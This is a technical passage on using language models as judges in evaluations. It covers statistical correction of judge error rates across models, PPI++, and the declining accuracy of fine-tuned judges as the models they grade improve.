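The judge's error rates can differ between two models that have the same J, so equal J values don't make a shared correction safe. If the judge passed 80% of B's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, J would be 0.6 for both models. B's pass rate would be 53%, and correcting it with the judge's error rates on A would give 38%, although 55% of B's answers are right. An evaluator should therefore compare a and b separately.

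The shared correction is riskiest when two models are nearly equal in accuracy. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003, and the differences in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ estimates were within 0.01 of zero and their intervals included the true difference, so PPI++ is the safer choice when labels from both models are available.

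Error rates can also vary with a feature of the answers, such as length. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each group is. This helps if B's wrong answers pass more often only because they are longer. But it needs enough labels in every group and can't remove a bias that nobody has thought of.

### Judges fine-tuned for the purpose

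Someone with many graded examples can fine-tune a model to act as a judge. Such judges can match larger prompted models at a lower running cost, but some adapt poorly to different prompts. Biskupski and Kleber found that Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge, behaved unexpectedly with every prompt except its developers' own.

Fine-tuned judges can also become less accurate as the models they judge improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT, DPO or both to train three models to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from older, weaker models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the judges on new questions, with answers from stronger models that solved 42% to 50% of the set. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer whichever order the pair was shown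 in.

All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Outdated training data may not explain the whole drop, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Retraining gives cleaner evidence because the old and new judges can be compared on the same answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers by 4.0 to 7.6 points when training included DPO, but by only 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT alone. Much of the drop for SFT judges may therefore come from harder answers, while DPO judges seem to depend on up-to-date training data.

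Retraining sometimes made judges slightly worse at grading the older models' answers. The retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on those answers than judges trained on them. Continuing to train an existing judge on new answers balanced performance on old and new answers better than training on either set alone. All the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, so an evaluator who changes the subject of a test should recheck a fine-tuned judge even if the models being tested haven't changed.

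### Rechecking when the models change

A prompted judge's error rates can change when the models it marks change, even though the judge doesn't learn from them. A new model may make subtler mistakes, write longer answers, or make more of the same factual errors as the judge. The judge may also change if an online service updates it, so whoever runs the evaluation should record the judge's exact version and prompt.

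Each new model therefore needs its own human labels. Thirty randomly chosen answers meet Arawjo's minimum for PPI++, but they are too few to estimate error rates precisely. If 12 of the 30 are wrong and the judge passes four of those, the 95% interval for b runs from roughly 14% to 61%. That range includes both the 30% and the 50% from the example of models A and B, so we couldn't tell whether the old correction was still safe to use. Labelling 100 of the new model's wrong answers would narrow the interval to about 18 percentage points wide.
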